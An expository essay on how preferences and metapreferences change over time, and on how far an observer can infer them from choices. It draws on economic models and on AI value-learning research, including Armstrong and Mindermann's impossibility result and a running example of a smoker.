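This depends on the music lover valuing a quiet evening below 5. Suppose she would value it at 6, perhaps because she hums to herself at home. Half a love of music then makes quiet evenings more pleasant too. A woman with λ = 0.55 who adopts the half-and-half worldview values a quiet evening and a concert equally, at 5.5, and in the model's equilibrium stays at home. From where she starts, the options are worth:

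- 5 for each evening if she stays as she is;
- 5.15 for each concert if she becomes a full music lover;
- 5.225 for each quiet evening if she goes halfway.

She would most like to go halfway and stop. But her halfway self judges by a different worldview and values a life of concerts at about 7.1, against 5.5 for staying put, so it completes the change. Her first self foresees this and can't prevent it, but goes halfway anyway because it gives her one better evening. An observer with only her diary would see a quiet evening followed by a run of concerts, and would date the change to the first concert, which is one period too late.

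In an extension of the model, the woman also chooses how flexible her next self will be. If she moves only a little, so that her next self still strictly prefers to stay at home, she makes that self as inflexible as she can to slow down her successors.

Liu adds a case in which a person never settles on one worldview. Each of two worldviews values its own favourite activity at 1, the other's at −3 and a third activity at 0. A woman who holds the two in equal parts values either favourite at −1. Converting to one side is worth (1 − λ) − λ = 1 − 2λ to her, against 0 for the third activity. If λ is above 1/2, she therefore always chooses the third activity and never comes close to either pure worldview. Bernheim and colleagues had conjectured that inflexible people would end up with a pure worldview.

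The exception requires an exact tie between the worldviews that value an activity most. Liu also proves that if every activity the person might choose has a single worldview that values it most, any stationary equilibrium eventually leads her to a pure worldview. But when the tie is only slightly broken, she may keep choosing the compromise for as long as she is observed, while the weights in her worldview shift. Steady choices are therefore weak evidence that a person's preferences are stable.

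### When circumstances change a worldview

In Bernheim and colleagues' theory, a temporary obstacle, such as a spell of high prices, can have permanent effects. They prove, for cases like the first concert table, that if an authority bans one of the two activities for long enough, a person adopts the worldview that suits the other and keeps it after the ban ends. A tax or subsidy has the same effect if it lasts long enough and is large enough to determine what she does.

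A non-lover with λ = 0.8 values a life of concerts at 9 − 5.6 = 3.4 and would never choose it freely. Suppose she can only go to concerts for the next nine periods, and she counts each period at 90% of the one before. If she stays a non-lover and returns to quiet evenings afterwards, she gets a weighted average of about 3.2 per period. Learning to love music is worth 3.4, so she adopts the taste and still goes to concerts after the nine periods are over.

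A smoker could adapt to a price rise in the same way. Restoring the old price would then be a poor test of why she quit. She still would not smoke, so her preferences would seem to have changed for reasons unrelated to money, even though the price rise caused the change.

### What stays fixed at the top

In Hayashi's model, the preference at period 0 is fixed, and the person never chose it. Earlier selves pick all the later preferences, and later selves carry out the plan because of dynamic consistency. A system designed to serve a stable preference could try to serve the one at period 0. But in a real life it is hard to say when period 0 was, and if it was in childhood, the person's parents did much of the choosing. Marcus Pivato's related model has no final level, since each evaluation of one's preferences can itself be evaluated.

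In Bernheim and colleagues' theory, the starting worldview can lose all its influence in one step. The rule for choosing worldviews, the list of available worldviews and, in the basic model, λ all stay fixed. λ is the weight given to a person's present view, for example a woman's present view of concerts, relative to her future enjoyment of them. It is not a preference for anything, so two people with the same λ can want opposite things.

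The theory also leaves less room than Hayashi's for metapreferences in Frankfurt's sense. People use their present worldview to value concerts, but not to value being a music lover. If a woman enjoys concerts but is ashamed to be the sort of person who does, the theory has no term for her shame.

Metapreferences can nevertheless shift in this theory, sometimes without the person foreseeing it. Bernheim and colleagues consider naive people, who expect to keep whatever worldview they adopt next. Suppose there are also opera lovers, who value opera at 11, while music lovers value it at 6 and non-lovers of music at −7. At λ = 0.35, a non-lover values becoming a music lover at 6.55, staying as she is at 5, and becoming an opera lover at 4.7. She becomes a music lover and expects to remain one. But as a music lover she values becoming an opera lover at 9.25 and remaining a music lover at 9, so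 she changes again.

At first she preferred staying as she was to becoming an opera lover, but later she wanted to become one. Her metapreference has shifted, although λ and the rule have not. If she had foreseen the second step, she might not have taken the first. Bernheim and colleagues show that when each activity has a worldview made for it, naive people never return to a worldview they have left, because each switch increases how much they enjoy their favourite activity, here from 5 to 9 to 11. But by her original standards, she ends up worse off than if she had never changed.

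Hayashi's model has no counterpart to this. In it, a later self's metapreference can differ from an earlier self's only if the earlier self knowingly passed it on. Neither model covers a smoker who at 30 enjoyed being a person with a vice and later stopped enjoying it without having decided anything. Hayashi's model would require her to have chosen the change in advance, and Bernheim and colleagues' model would require her to have had the new worldview among her options and preferred it. Both models also derive choices from utilities, whereas an observer has to work backwards from the choices, as Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2023) do.

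## What a history of choices can reveal about a metapreference

Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2023), in *Revealed deliberate preference change*, ask when a series of changing choices could have come from one fixed metapreference. Their analyst knows what a person chose in each of several periods, but not what that person thinks of her own preferences. They require that the person can justify any change by pointing to an attribute of the options that has started or stopped mattering to her, and that her successive changes are consistent with one another. They prove that a history meets both requirements exactly when a single metapreference could have guided every change in it.

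### The hiring example

In Boissonnet and colleagues' 2020 draft, the main example is an employer who compares job candidates. The model treats each candidate as a bundle of attributes: a candidate may have a degree, may have experience and may be Black. At any time only some attributes are relevant, meaning that they affect the employer's choices, and she need not be conscious of which. She compares two candidates by ignoring their irrelevant attributes and ranking what is left with a fixed "attribute ordering". If Mₜ is the set of relevant attributes in period t, then

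she prefers x to y in period t if x ∩ Mₜ ranks above y ∩ Mₜ

Suppose all three attributes are relevant at first, and her ordering puts a Black candidate below an otherwise identical candidate who is not Black. She then becomes aware that race affects her decisions. She does not want to discriminate, so she makes race irrelevant. Her attribute ordering has not changed, but race no longer enters the comparison, so two candidates who differ only in race are now tied.

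Her awareness limits what she can change. Between one period and the next she becomes aware of some set of attributes, Aₜ, perhaps through the news or a conversation, and she can switch only those attributes on or off. The sets she can reach are the sets M for which

Mₜ \ Aₜ ⊆ M ⊆ Mₜ ∪ Aₜ

Her next relevant set is whichever of these her metapreference ranks highest. She can always keep the set she has. She has two sets to choose from if she is aware only of race, and four if she is aware of race and experience. Without this limit, she would choose her favourite set immediately and never change again.

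The model therefore holds fixed both the attribute ordering, which serves as an underlying preference, and the metapreference. The employer does not look ahead to later changes, whereas people in Bernheim and colleagues' theory can.

Two people who share both orderings can still disagree. Boissonnet and colleagues describe two voters who prefer right-wing candidates to left-wing ones and honest candidates to corrupt ones but, when they count both ideology and corruption, prefer a corrupt right-winger to an honest left-winger. Both voters would rather count corruption alone than count both, and would rather count both than ideology alone. One voter becomes aware of ideology first and starts to count it. She is no longer questioning it when she later adds corruption, so she counts both and prefers the corrupt right-winger. The other voter becomes aware of corruption first. When ideology comes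 up later, she leaves it out and prefers the honest left-winger. A difference in first-order preferences is therefore poor evidence of a difference in metapreferences.

### Four conditions

The simplest version of the model assumes that the attribute ordering is strict, so that it contains no ties. The employer is then indifferent between two candidates only if they differ solely in irrelevant attributes. The analyst calls an attribute "revealed relevant" if adding it to some candidate, with nothing else changed, makes a difference to what she chooses. Her choices have to meet four conditions:

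- **Consistency within a period.** If some of the candidates she would choose from a long list are also on a shorter one, those are exactly the candidates she would choose from the shorter list.
- **Justified indifference.** She is never indifferent between candidates who differ in a revealed relevant attribute.
- **Consistency between periods.** If two candidates have the same relevant attributes in one year as two other candidates have in another year, she ranks the two pairs in the same way.
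- **Limited reversals.** Take any change from Mₜ to Mₜ₊₁. Every later relevant set, unless it is Mₜ₊₁ itself, must differ from Mₜ in some attribute that she did not switch in that change.

The 2020 draft required consistency only between two periods at a time, which is not quite enough. An employer might consider just two qualifications each year, ranking a degree above experience in year 1, experience above good references in year 2, and good references above a degree in year 3. No two of these years conflict, but no single ordering fits all three. In their 2022 draft, Boissonnet and colleagues strengthened the condition to rule out such loops over any number of periods.

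With that repair, they prove that a history meets the four conditions if and only if some combination of a strict attribute ordering, a metapreference and a sequence of awareness would produce it. They also prove that the revealed set of relevant attributes is the only one that fits such a history, provided the candidates vary enough for the analyst to tell the attributes apart.

The condition on reversals holds because she can always keep her current set of attributes. She therefore only changes to a set that her metapreference ranks higher, so any new set she adopts later must rank above Mₜ₊₁. If that later set differed from Mₜ only in attributes she switched in the first change, she could have reached it then, and would have chosen it. She may still reverse an earlier decision when something new comes up. In the 2022 draft, an employer makes gender irrelevant and later relevant again because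 of an affirmative action policy. The analyst should treat that policy as a further attribute.

The history reveals much less about the metapreference than about the first-order preferences. Three attributes give eight possible sets of relevant attributes, and so 28 pairs of sets to compare. An employer who stops treating race as relevant and changes nothing else has revealed how she ranks only one of those pairs. If she never changes, she has revealed nothing about her metapreference, because she may be content with her preferences or may never have questioned them.

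A revealed metapreference doesn't have to be a moral view either. Boissonnet and colleagues call it a "purely behavioral object". Someone who wants to live sustainably and learns what meat production does to the environment may start to take this into account and eat less meat. Or she may decide to ignore it because she likes meat, and the model would represent that decision as a metapreference too.

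### Indifference or disregard

If the attribute ordering can contain ties, an employer may treat Black and non-Black candidates alike for either of two reasons. She may consider race but be indifferent to it because she thinks it has no bearing on productivity, or she may refuse on principle to consider it. Her choices are the same in both cases. More generally, Boissonnet and colleagues prove that any set containing all the revealed relevant attributes fits a single period's choices equally well. For example, if a degree is the only revealed relevant attribute of the three, four sets fit.

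The difference can affect later choices. In the example, both employers learn that colleges have begun to favour minority applicants, so a degree now indicates less about a Black candidate. The indifferent employer does not want to discriminate, so she may stop counting degrees for anyone. The principled employer may start to consider race and mark down Black graduates. For the indifferent employer, race was what Boissonnet and colleagues call a background attribute, which affects how her preferences change without affecting her choices at the time.

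In this version of the model, the analyst must propose an explanation, which lists the attributes that switched between each pair of periods. The history fits the model if the employer is consistent within each period and at least one explanation keeps the attribute ordering the same, has changes that add up from one period to the next, and contains no forbidden reversal. Usually more than one explanation is possible, so one that meets these conditions may not be the true one.

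### A history that no fixed metapreference produces

Boissonnet and colleagues illustrate the condition on reversals with a three-period history in which the relevant sets are {m₁}, then {m₁, m₂, m₃}, then {m₁, m₂}. If m₁ is a degree, m₂ experience and m₃ race, the employer considers only degrees in year 1, adds experience and race in year 2, and drops race in year 3.

| Change | She must have been aware of | She chose | She could have had |
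|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 to year 2 | experience, race | {degree, experience, race} | {degree}, {degree, experience}, {degree, race} |
| Year 2 to year 3 | race | {degree, experience} | {degree, experience, race} |

In the first change she preferred counting all three attributes to counting only degrees and experience, and in the second she preferred the reverse. No single ranking of the sets of attributes can contain both preferences, whatever else she was aware of.

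If ties are possible, the one remaining explanation is that race was a background attribute in year 1. In that case, her first set was {degree, race}, the first change added only experience, and {degree, experience} was not yet available. This explanation holds only if race made no difference in year 2 between candidates without experience, which the analyst can check.

Boissonnet and colleagues interpret a forbidden reversal as a sign that a person did not change her preferences rationally, and mention nudges, conformism and random variation as causes. A shift in her metapreference would explain it just as well. This employer might have thought in year 1 that race was fair to consider, and been ashamed of that view by year 3. The test would then have correctly rejected a fixed metapreference, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she had not deliberated.

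An analyst could also defend the assumption that the metapreference is fixed by finding a fourth attribute that became relevant in year 3. Boissonnet and colleagues therefore advise researchers to commit to a list of attributes before they look at the choices.

### If the metapreference can shift

Boissonnet and colleagues' theorem is about a fixed metapreference. The following extension is not theirs, but it uses only their definitions. Suppose the employer may have a different metapreference for each change, and take any sequence of relevant sets. For each change, let her be aware of exactly the attributes she switched, and let her metapreference rank the set she moved to above all others. Her choices then match the history at every step. Since this works for every sequence, the condition on reversals is no longer needed, and only the other three remain.

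The employer's first-order preferences are as well identified as before. In the strict case, each year's choices still determine which attributes were relevant that year and how she ranked the candidates. The rule by which her preferences change is less well identified. Of the 40,320 strict rankings of eight sets, 10,080 fit her change from year 1 to year 2, and 20,160 fit her change from year 2 to year 3. An analyst who had seen the first two years could have ruled out three of the eight sets for year 3 if the metapreference were fixed, but all eight are possible if it may shift at any time.

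A single change in choices can always be explained without a shift in metapreference, because the condition on reversals applies only when there are at least three periods. The woman who smoked at 30 but not at 40 might always have thought that her health should count, but only become aware of it at 39. Or she might have been aware of it all along and changed her mind about whether it should count. A record with only that one change can't distinguish between these explanations, even if it includes her choices from every possible menu at both ages.

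### Limiting the number of shifts

Explaining the three-period history requires exactly one shift in metapreference. A fixed metapreference cannot produce this history, but two metapreferences can, because there are only two changes to explain. An analyst can therefore make the theory testable again by limiting the number of shifts.

The analyst can find the smallest number of shifts that a longer history needs by working forward from the first period. She keeps the same metapreference until a change breaks the condition on reversals. She then assigns that change to a new metapreference and checks later changes only against those since the shift. An employer who drops race in year 2, counts it again in year 3 and drops it again in year 4 needs two shifts, so those choices fail the test if the analyst allows at most one. A history of T periods never needs more than T − 2 shifts. The shortest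 history that could fail the test therefore covers four periods when the analyst allows one shift, and each further shift allowed adds another period.

The smallest number of shifts does not always determine when they happened. Suppose our employer also starts to count references in year 3, then drops both race and references in year 4. One shift is enough to explain her choices, but it could have happened before or after she began to count references.

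Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, studied a similar problem with choices from different menus. Any pattern of choices among N options can be explained with N − 1 different rankings, so they proposed looking for the smallest number that works, and regarded an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it needs. They count rankings, whereas the limit above counts shifts. An employer who alternates every year between two metapreferences needs only two rankings but many shifts. If people do alternate like this, perhaps with their mood or company, it would be better to limit the number of metapreferences. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus Preferences*, take a similar approach to first-order preferences, and find the smallest change in tastes that would explain people's purchases, including tobacco.

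Another way to keep a theory of changing preferences testable is to restrict the direction of change. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) considers a household that can buy a newer car or keep the old one and give more to charity. The car is better for the household now, but the gift is better in the hereafter. If a series of prompts draws more and more attention to the hereafter, the household may switch from the car to the gift but can't switch back. With n options on a menu, it can change its choice at most n − 1 times. Ertemel's test also works when the analyst has seen only some of the household's choices after a prompt. But it requires three things that an analyst rarely knows about ten years of somebody's life: how they ranked everything before the prompts, how they rank the options on the dimension that the prompts emphasise, and that the prompts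 push in only one direction.

### What the test needs from the data

Boissonnet and colleagues' theorem requires the employer's choice from every possible menu in every period. Three attributes give seven kinds of candidate with at least one attribute, and 120 menus of two or more kinds. A fourth attribute raises these numbers to 15 and 32,752. *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2021) points out that even experimenters can rarely collect choices from every menu, since ten options make 1,013 choice problems. If the analyst assumes consistency within each period, it is enough to observe choices from every pair, of which there are 21 for three attributes and 105 for four.

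The analyst also needs to know when a person was indifferent between options. If an employer finds two candidates equally good and hires one, the record looks the same as if she had preferred that one. An attribute is irrelevant only if she is indifferent to it, so a list of people hired cannot show that any attribute is irrelevant. An experimenter can let people say that they are indifferent, but employers and shoppers seldom have a reason to say so.

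Real options do not come in every combination of attributes. If all the experienced applicants in a town are men, an employer who prefers them may value experience, prefer men, or both. The 2022 draft treats the two attributes as relevant together until some pair of candidates separates them. This is cautious, but it would hide a change in which the employer stopped discriminating against women and continued to value experience.

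If some choices are unobserved, a theory can appear to fit when it doesn't. De Clippel and Rozen give the example of someone who picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. Each choice on its own is compatible with a theory that people pick an option that nothing else on the menu beats. But if all three options were on the menu, each would be beaten by another, so the theory couldn't predict any choice. An analyst who checks only the menus she has observed would wrongly accept the theory.

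A missing period can have the opposite effect and make it look as if the metapreference shifted when it did not. Suppose that between years 1 and 2 of the three-period history, the employer began to count race, and some months later experience. Her relevant sets were then {degree}, {degree, race}, {degree, experience, race} and {degree, experience}. A single metapreference that ranks these sets in that order, from worst to best, explains every change. An analyst with only annual data would have missed the second set and inferred a shift. A mistake can also make a shift appear, since one misread CV may be enough to make race look relevant again.

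Even the simpler question of whether first-order preferences are stable has been hard to answer from household records. *It's complicated* (2026), which tests for stable preferences between singles and couples, decisively rejects stability in a Dutch panel for 2009, 2010 and 2012. It does not reject stability in a Russian panel for 2012 to 2014 (p = 0.138), but prices vary so little over three consecutive years that the test could easily have missed a change. Longer records contain more choices, and *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), which uses shoppers' scanner data, points out that this alone makes choices combined from two periods more likely to fail a consistency test. People may also still be finding out what they like, which would change their choices even if their tastes were fixed. Ferreira and Gravel's *Revealing preference discovery* develops tests of that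 explanation for choices observed in chronological order.

Knowing what a person was aware of would help an analyst interpret their choices. Boissonnet and colleagues suggest that an experimenter could control awareness by drawing attention to particular attributes, as one study of grocery shoppers did by posting prices that included tax. Suppose the experimenter shows an employer in two successive years that race affects her hiring. She changes nothing after the first year and stops considering race after the second. An analyst who saw only her choices could explain them by saying that she hadn't noticed the problem until the second year. An analyst who also knew that she was aware of it both times would have to conclude that her metapreference had shifted from counting race to not counting it.

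That inference depends on her being able to switch off any attribute she is aware of. Many smokers know that cigarettes harm them, wish that this knowledge would move them to quit, and go on smoking for years. The model cannot represent such a person. If the woman who smoked at 30 had been one of them, an analyst who knew what she was aware of would conclude that she preferred to disregard her health until she was nearly 40 and that her metapreference shifted in the year she quit, even though she had wanted to quit all along.

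## Why the same behaviour fits many accounts of what someone wants

Some smokers want to quit but keep failing. An analyst who allows for this has to infer both what a person wants and how well she acts on it from the same choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that choices alone are not enough to determine what she wants, even if the analyst knows everything she would ever do.

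### Planners and rewards

A person can be modelled as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns R into a policy, which fixes what she does in every situation. The pair fits her if p(R) = π, where π is the policy she actually follows.

Suppose there are only two actions, smoking and not smoking, and she smokes. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | What would serve her |
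|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cigarettes |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | No cigarettes |
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Neither matters |

Any reward function fits a policy π when it is paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always returns π. No behaviour can therefore rule out any reward function.

Suppose a woman either wants to smoke or wants not to, and is never indifferent. A planner is a rule that picks an action for each of these two preferences. There are four possible planners (rational, anti-rational, always smoke, never smoke), so there are eight pairs of preference and planner. Seeing her smoke eliminates four pairs. She wants to smoke in two of the remaining four and wants not to in the other two, so if all eight were equally likely to begin with, the analyst has learned nothing about what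 she wants.

An assistant can't avoid the problem by being cautious. If it gives her cigarettes with probability q, and a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, its expected loss is 1 − q if she wants them and q if she doesn't. One of these is always at least 1/2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function.

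Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder problem even when the planner is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that many reward functions can account for the same behaviour of a person who is assumed to be rational. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the choices of a noisily rational person determine her rewards except for a "potential", an amount subtracted when she enters a state and added back when she leaves it. These amounts cancel out over time and don't change which plan is best. The ambiguity therefore does little harm while her surroundings work in the same way, whereas mistaking an anti-rational planner for a rational one would reverse the advice based on her inferred rewards.

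A good fit also does not show that the analyst has the right planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the noisily rational model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring.

### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

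1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. A pair that fits therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build some very crude pairs with a few more lines of code. One is the indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives her a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Reversing both signs gives a third.
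3. These crude pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair that fits can be.
4. A sensible pair has to include a great deal more, such as which of her habits are biases and how strong each one is. Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair is therefore probably more complex than the crude ones.

The last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. If her behaviour comes from wants and biases, a sensible pair may be the shortest way to generate it, even if that pair is very complicated. The argument could also prove too much, because a physicist could call a list of everything that ever happens a law of nature, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

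But a narrower version of the argument survives this objection. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), in which her preferences are reversed and she is bad at satisfying them. The second pair needs only two extra minus signs, so we can hardly choose between them on simplicity. Stuart Armstrong observes in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either. But two sets of preferences can predict the same behaviour and still call for opposite kinds of help.

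### Adding time

The result also covers people who change, because the "situation" in a policy can include a person's whole history. Suppose that the woman smokes at 30 and not at 40, in the same circumstances. The two-action count now depends on what the analyst allows to change:

| What may change | Possible histories | Histories that fit | What she wanted, in those that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
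| Planner and reward | 64 | 16 | Anything at either age |
| Reward only | 16 | 2 | Different things at 30 and 40 |
| Planner only | 32 | 8 | The same thing at both ages |

The analyst can assume that her planner stayed the same and conclude that her wants changed, or assume that her wants stayed the same and conclude that her planner changed. Her choices fit both accounts, so they don't show whether she wanted to smoke at 30. Stigler and Becker in effect hold both her wants and her planner fixed, so they must explain her behaviour by a change in her circumstances or in her stock of past consumption.

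### Four accounts of the smoker

Nobody would seriously suggest that she is anti-rational. But there are also several sensible accounts of why she stopped. Suppose that she tends to smoke when the pull of a cigarette is greater than the harm she expects from it plus her resistance, meaning the effort she puts into not letting the craving move her. The numbers below are for ages 30 and 40:

| Account | Pull | Expected harm | Resistance | Pull minus the rest |
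|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her bodily state changed | 5 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 2 → −2 |
| Her taste changed, as she had always hoped | 6 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 2 → −2 |
| Her metapreference changed | 5 → 5 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 4 | 2 → −2 |
| She corrected a mistake | 5 → 5 | 3 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 2 → −2 |

In the first account, she ranks pleasure and health the same way at 40 as she did at 30, but the effects of her past smoking wore off during a long stay in hospital, and she no longer gets much pleasure from cigarettes. In the second, she wished at both ages that she didn't want cigarettes. The wish was too weak to stop her at 30, but she eventually lost the taste for them and was glad. In the third, she rather liked having a vice at 30 but disliked it by 40. She still craves cigarettes every day but resists. In the fourth, she believed that her "light" brand did little harm until a doctor told her otherwise.

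All four accounts predict the same behaviour. With β = 1 in the usual formula, she smokes on 88% of occasions at 30 and 12% at 40. A price rise would also reduce her smoking by the same amount in each account, so her reactions to prices would not help us tell them apart.

At 45 she asks her assistant for a cigarette. What it should do depends on which account is true:

- If only her bodily state had changed, a stressful year may have brought back the pull. She knows the harm and weighs it as she always has, so the assistant has little reason to object.
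- If she had lost a taste that she never wanted, a cigarette might revive it. The assistant should remind her how glad she was to be rid of it.
- If she has been resisting a craving, today she may be losing. Nicotine gum could help her, whereas it might do harm if the craving had gone. But she has changed her mind about the craving once and may have done so again, in which case she might resent the gum.
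- If she had corrected a mistake, the assistant should find out what she believes now. She may have read that some new brand is harmless. It should tell her that this is false and leave the decision to her.

The advice about the lost taste and the resisted craving assumes that the assistant should give priority to her metapreference. Whether it should is a separate question, but even an assistant with a settled view on that would not know from her choices which advice to give.

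### Letting metapreferences decide what counts as bias

Before the impossibility proof, Armstrong had suggested a way to draw the line between wants and errors. In *Learning (meta-)preferences* he proposed that an AI system model what a person wants as

reward = revealed preference + bias term

where her higher-order preferences alone determine the bias term. A feature of her decisions counts as a bias only if she regards it as one at some level. She might disown a factor that influences her, such as prejudice or worry, or she might want her decisions to have some property that they lack, such as consistency over time.

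At 30, the smoker's choices reveal a preference of 2 for smoking. If she disowns the whole pull of 5, the bias term is −5 and her corrected reward is −3, so the assistant should help her quit. If she disowns only the part that comes from withdrawal, say 1, and is happy to keep the pleasure, the corrected reward is 1 and she still wants to smoke. The assistant therefore has to know how much of her smoking the craving explains, as well as that she wants to be rid of the craving.

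Armstrong assumes that higher-order preferences take precedence over lower-order ones. A person might want to stop procrastinating but also want to protect her imagination, and this third-order preference could overrule part of the wish to stop. Another of his examples shows why the higher levels are needed. Someone who takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid looking greedy is letting her choice between two pieces depend on what else is on offer. Even if she agrees, as many people would, that it should not, she would probably stand by her choice, and so side with her first-order preference against her own principle. Armstrong stops two levels above that principle because he is unsure that an endless series would converge.

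The system still has to find out what her metapreferences are. People know their own only roughly, and Armstrong worries that an AI system could influence their answers by choosing which questions to ask. As a precaution, he considers using only data that the system couldn't have affected, such as her behaviour over the past year. The system would then learn what she wanted last year, which is a drawback if her metapreferences have shifted since.

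Armstrong and Mindermann's own paper contains a further difficulty for this proposal. They note that the order of questions can change how people assess their values, and conclude that an analyst can't simply rely on a person's judgement of her own rationality.

### Consistency and the date of a metapreference

Armstrong argues that an analyst can't identify biases just by looking for inconsistency, without asking about metapreferences. Someone who keeps travelling back and forth between two cities may seem to have circular preferences, until we learn that she lives in one and works in the other. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, he gives the example of wanting oranges only after a week of apples. He adds that a person may have a metapreference for following different tastes at different times.

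An analyst can make any inconsistent preference consistent by adding dates or circumstances to it. "Smoke at 30 and not at 40", for example, is a consistent preference about cigarettes at two dates. Armstrong writes that something like a wish for a certain amount of company each week could be treated as an error, a preference in its own right, or a means to something else, such as feeling connected to people. An analyst who calls too many things errors will leave the person with hardly any preferences, and one who accepts everything will count every passing mood. Treating too much as a means is also dangerous, because an AI system might then replace the person's friends with whatever produces the feeling most easily. In Armstrong's view, a person's metapreferences determine which treatment is right, and therefore what counts as consistent for that person.

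It follows that when a metapreference shifts, the line between bias and preference moves with it. Take the account in which the smoker's metapreference changed. At 30 she was content with her craving, and would have regarded her later resistance as priggishness. At 40 she disowns the craving and stands by the resistance. If we remove from her choices whatever each metapreference disowns, we get:

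| | Her choices at 30 | Her choices at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by her metapreference at 30 | 2 (wants to smoke) | 2 (wants to smoke) |
| Corrected by her metapreference at 40 | −3 (wants not to) | −7 (wants not to) |

By her standards at 30, she wanted to smoke all along and developed a bias against it, whereas by her standards at 40, she never really wanted to smoke and has overcome a bias. Both accounts give her a stable preference, but in opposite directions. More data may therefore not settle whether she changed her mind or corrected a mistake, because the answer can depend on whose standard of error the analyst adopts. The bias term needs to be tied to the standards she held at a particular date, which Armstrong's formula doesn't specify.

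Armstrong hoped that an AI system might eventually handle changing preferences by formalising people's preferences about such changes. But those preferences can change too. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* describes his later agenda as sorting a person's partial preferences by level and combining them from the top down, revising the procedure after each level. Under this kind of scheme, a change in the top-level preferences could alter how all the lower-level ones are treated.

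### Shared assumptions and more data

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, to learn preferences, the analyst needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that observation can't supply. They do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which programmers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". These labels help an algorithm interpret psychology papers, fiction and everything else people have written about one another. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are so entangled that the algorithm goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond the labelled examples. Armstrong thinks anchoring, for instance,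 is formally very similar to a taste.

Current language models have read much of this material and can explain what anchoring is, which supports the optimistic scenario in textbook cases. Shared assumptions also rule out the anti-rational and indifferent smokers. They help much less in choosing among the four accounts of why she quit, because most people would find all four believable. People also disagree about harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

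Collecting data from more settings removes much of the ambiguity if the person is perfectly rational. But it doesn't get around the impossibility proof, which already assumes that the analyst knows what the person would do in every setting. Paul Christiano calls inferring what someone wants from such complete knowledge the "easy goal inference problem", and thinks that it remains wide open. To do better than a person would do for herself, an assistant has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Predicting her behaviour more accurately doesn't identify those mistakes, so Christiano considers the model of her errors "the main affair". He also suspects that cognitive science may show that the question was not well defined.

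When metapreferences can change, data from more settings may reflect different values from the ones we want to infer. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay by Rohin Shah, describes a thought experiment in which we collect data by placing a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of her life so far. A commenter objects that someone with different experiences would become a different person with different values. A smoker given false memories of her father dying of lung cancer might well hate her craving, but this would show very little about whether she hates it in her real life.

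A more everyday objection to the impossibility result is that people read each other's wishes all the time. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that people have little trouble allowing for one another's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must be relying on assumptions they did not learn from observation. Armstrong thinks people infer wishes largely through empathy, by projecting their own wants and beliefs onto the other person. An algorithm could perhaps copy this ability, but it would first have to find it among everything else a human brain does, which may already require some understanding of minds.

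People's success at inferring what others want is good evidence that the problem is manageable in ordinary cases, but weaker evidence that it is manageable when metapreferences shift. For example, a friend who projects her own dislike of smoking onto the woman at 30 would conclude that the woman had always wanted to quit.

### Learning biases from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated agents moving around small grids with rewards on seven squares. Some agents were myopic, some overconfident and some prone to temptation. A neural network had to work out how an agent planned and what it wanted. The researchers then measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. They also measured how well each method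 predicted an agent's actions on new grids, shown here for the agent that made no errors:

| Method | Reward earned, average over all agents | Actions predicted, error-free agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume it is noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% | 63.6% |
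| Learn the planner, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method in the last row predicted actions best but learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem appearing in an experiment. The other two learning methods did better on average than either fixed assumption, but both needed more than the demonstrations. One was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, and the other assumed that agents are close to optimal. The neural network was also an imprecise planner. For the error-free agent, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered less than 90%.

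Shah and colleagues assume that an agent plans the same way in all similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, and it is even stronger for someone observed over ten years. If the smoker used to put off quitting and has learned not to, a system that assumes the way she plans hasn't changed would have to attribute the improvement to a change in what she wants.

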